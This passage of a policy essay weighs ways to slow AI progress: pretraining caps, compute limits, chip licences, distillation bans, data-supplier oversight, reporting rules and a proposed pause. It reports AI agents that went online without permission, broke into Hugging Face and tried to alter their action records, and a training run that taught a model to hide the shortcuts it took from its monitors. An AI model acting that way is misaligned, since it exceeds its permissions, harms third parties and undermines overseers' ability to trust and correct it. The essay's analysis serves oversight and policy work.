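The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes a speed limit for AI; Anthropic replies that one measure isn't enough"), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

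These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had not proposed doing so, and he had acknowledged that perplexity doesn't measure advances outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project accept most of the objections but would still like developers to adopt the limit. They expect that a first standard, even an incomplete one, would make it easier to add others.

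### Unused progress

The automated search account raises a different problem, which is that laboratories could spend the time under a pretraining cap finding better ways to train models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Larsen and colleagues use the term "overhang" for progress that a developer has discovered but not yet used.

Suppose a developer's methods double in efficiency every six months during a two-year cap. By the end, the methods are 16 times as efficient, and the developer can use the whole gain in its first training run after the cap. A spy could also pass the methods to a rival that never accepted the cap.

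Larsen and colleagues point out that a cap still provides extra time, and that an overhang does net harm only if the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of that time. Governments might also lift the cap gradually or keep it. But Larsen and colleagues would much prefer a cap that also limits research on pretraining methods. They also think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

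Kaplan proposes tracking, alongside loss, a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would combine these measurements with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers should wait a set period after training a model before using it for research on more advanced AI.

Amodei's waiting period would directly slow the loop in the automated search account. If each generation of AI takes three months to develop and the wait adds a month, there are three generations a year instead of four. The wait would do less to slow progress that depends on human experts and physical experiments, because their work can continue without the newest model. Developers might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model and never declaring a new one. Only people inside the company could check for this,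 and Kaplan wants outside auditors to work there.

### Other ways to slow AI

The other main levers act on the inputs to AI progress. They differ in what they would slow under each account and in how easily developers could avoid them:

| Lever | Effect if automated search drives progress | Effect if data and feedback drive it | Visible from outside? | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
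| Cap on large training runs | Blocks the largest tests, but few trial runs | Blocks very large reinforcement learning runs | Fairly | Train more efficiently |
| Limit on experimental compute | Possibly large | Slows testing of data and tasks | Hardly | Disguise experiments as customer use |
| Licences for remote use of chips | Slows Chinese developers | Slows Chinese developers | Fairly | Rent through intermediaries |
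| Ban on training from rivals' outputs | Slows followers a little | Slows followers more | Partly | Use many accounts, or open models |
| Oversight of data suppliers | Small | Slows training for expert work | Yes | Make tasks in-house |
| Oversight of physical laboratories | Slows applications, not AI research | Slows learning from experiments | Yes | Move the work abroad |

### Caps on large training runs

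A large training run is hard to hide. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI, already uses 10²⁶ FLOPs as a threshold for extra duties, though not as a cap.

But on the day of Kaplan's reply, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute, including some that advanced the state of the art. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute") reports that he credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers.

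Lowering the limit would not work for long, because the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, on Epoch AI's best guess. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOPs to train today could be matched with 10²⁵ a year from now. That training run would need only about 3,200 of the chips in the example, and so few chips would be much easier to overlook.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws out a consequence for international agreements. Some plans would let research on algorithms become public because governments would monitor every computer cluster large enough to use it. If smaller clusters are enough, such plans could fail. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish said "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs.

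A cap on the compute used in a single training run would hardly affect the search for new methods. Patel and Han's largest experiments used 10¹⁹ FLOPs, one ten-millionth of the compute in a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The cap could still slow progress, because some methods save more as compute grows, and they could never be used in the large runs where they would save the most.

Under the data and feedback account, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOPs that included reinforcement learning would prevent at least one kind of advance. It would rule out the reinforcement learning run that Mechanize's founders wanted, which would be a thousand times larger than DeepSeek-R1's and use about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Developers could still collect better tasks and train smaller models on them.

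### Limits on experimental compute

If most research compute goes into trial runs, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, a limit on experiments would restrict research that a cap on large training runs misses. Such a limit would matter under both accounts, because new methods, datasets and training tasks all need testing.

How much a limit on experiments would slow AI research depends on whether researchers can make do with fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu made two estimates of this and got opposite results. If researchers can't make do with fewer, halving the number of experiments would roughly halve the research.

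Enforcement would be difficult because a data centre's size and electricity use don't show what its chips are computing. The same chips can run a model for customers in the morning and test a new training method in the afternoon. Reinforcement learning is especially easy to mistake for ordinary use, since most of the computing goes into having a model attempt tasks, which is also what customers use it for. An inspector would need access to the company's internal records to tell the difference.

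Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute, how much of their research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Published compute shares would help an inspector notice a sudden shift into research, but a company could make that shift within days. Larsen and colleagues warn of an overhang here too, because developers that move compute out of research under an agreement can move it back and cause a spike in progress.

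### Chips and rivals' outputs

The United States has tried to restrict compute by country. Chinese companies had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which let them use the chips without importing them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

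The rule could slow those companies under either account, because it takes compute both to test methods and to train on new tasks. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely.

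Renting chips is more visible than running experiments inside a company that owns its chips, because data centre operators know who pays them. A customer could still rent through a company registered elsewhere, or spread its work over many providers so that none supplies a significant amount. The rule also does not slow American developers, among whom an intelligence explosion seems most likely to begin. At best it lengthens their lead, which they could use to be more careful or to go faster.

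Restrictions on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, also slow followers more than leaders, but their importance depends more on which account is right. If good examples and tasks are the scarce input, distillation gives a follower a cheap copy of what a rival paid experts to produce. Distillation is less useful if better learning methods matter most, because a model's outputs don't reveal how its developer trained it.

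A developer can watch for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions, but a determined rival can spread the questions over thousands of accounts or buy the answers from a middleman. The rival can also use answers that other people have posted online, or download an open model and question it privately.

### Data suppliers and physical laboratories

Supplying expert data takes contracts, payments and thousands of workers, so a regulator could easily find the largest suppliers. It could require them to register, or to report orders for sensitive work such as designing pathogens. If the supply of experts still limits how fast developers can build tasks for professional work, such rules could slow AI progress in chosen fields without slowing it in others.

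Developers could bypass the suppliers of training tasks by writing tasks themselves or by learning from how customers use their products. Overseeing the suppliers would affect coding least, because AI systems already generate coding tasks cheaply, and AI research needs coding more than most other skills. Under the automated search account, this oversight would be nearly irrelevant, because better learning methods would replace most expert data.

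Even so, suppliers' orders would be useful as a warning. A laboratory that suddenly buys thousands of tasks in virology is probably about to train a model on virology, and a regulator could find this out months before anyone can test the model.

Physical laboratories are also easy to find, and many already need permits for drug trials or dangerous organisms. Stricter oversight could slow the step from an AI-designed molecule to a product under either account, but it would not slow AI research on software. Rules that delayed all laboratory work equally could also hold back defences more than attacks. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

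### Reporting automated research to governments

Most of these levers depend on information that only the developers have. Chan and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper lists Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among its authors, recommend requiring developers to report to governments and independent auditors. The reports could cover three subjects:

- **How likely an intelligence explosion is.** Companies would report how far compute, data, slow experiments and tasks that AI can't do are holding back research. They would also show how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.
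- **Whether one has started.** Useful signs include the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of improvements in efficiency.
- **Whether people remain in control.** Companies would explain how they decide to give AI a larger role in research, where it influences high-stakes decisions and what has gone wrong.

Existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that a company uses only internally or don't specify what the company should measure. A 2026 incident shows why internal use matters. OpenAI had about 1,200 internal agents working on separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share models. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. McCandlish says relying only on the 10²⁶ threshold left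 this incident outside the rules.

Reports alone might not be enough, so Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent inspectors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Governments could limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

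Required reports would be valuable whichever account is right, because they could help settle the dispute. But the proposed measurements focus on automated research. The proposed split of research spending has no line for data, and none of Anthropic's three published measurements covers it. A government could learn exactly how much research AI performs and still not know whether the gains came from new methods or from tasks that experts wrote. Adding a line for spending on data and environments, including those built in-house, would fix this with little extra work.

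### Christiano's call for a pause

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in a personal capacity that developers should pause work on better algorithms. He sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if there is no slowdown (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Christiano's first reason for the pause is the risk of theft. If developers can't protect their models and research secrets, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. American developers would then find it very hard to slow down, even if they saw their own systems going wrong. He would therefore have developers pause until both are secure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano also wants alignment to be ready,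 and sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

If the automated search account is right, this pause targets the main cause of acceleration and avoids the overhang that a cap on perplexity would create. But it would be very hard to verify. A new training method may be a few lines of code tested in small runs, and researchers can't be made to forget an idea. The same research often has another purpose, such as making a model cheaper to run.

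A pause would also need to define what counts as an algorithm. Patel and Han attributed about two thirds of the doublings in efficiency to better data, at least in small models. If a pause covered network designs and training methods but not data filtering, AI-written text or new environments, much of the progress they measured could continue. If it covered all of those, it would stop most work on improving models, including work that makes them safer. No one has explained how outsiders could check compliance nearly as convincingly as Christiano has argued for acting quickly.

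### Whether data is easier to steer

In 2016, Wissner-Gross suggested that concentrating on datasets might be a simpler way to make AI safe. This makes some sense, because people can examine a dataset before training a model on it and leave out instructions for making weapons. A better learning method tends to improve every ability at once, whereas records of legal work mainly improve a model's legal work. So if progress depends on data, society could allow it in some fields and delay it in others.

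The first difficulty is the amount of text. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, or very roughly 25 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 190,000 years to finish. A program therefore has to inspect the text, and people can check only samples of its work.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples, so people choose the tasks and the rewards but not what the model learns from them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, which looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to write less about shortcuts,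 which made them harder for people to detect.

This mistake is evidence against the idea that choosing the training signal amounts to choosing the behaviour, though it was one mistake in one run, and Google found it. A developer with thousands of environments has thousands of graders to get right, and a model can learn to hack its reward by exploiting any that are wrong. The mistake doesn't show that progress through methods is easier to steer, since automated researchers would also train their models with rewards. Christiano thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

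Controlling training data would also stop working as a way to steer AI progress if models became able to learn a subject from very little data, as both Forethought and Mechanize's founders expect them to. Developers could test for this by leaving one harmless subject out of training and measuring how much of a short textbook each new model needs to learn it. If each generation needs less, controlling data is becoming less effective.
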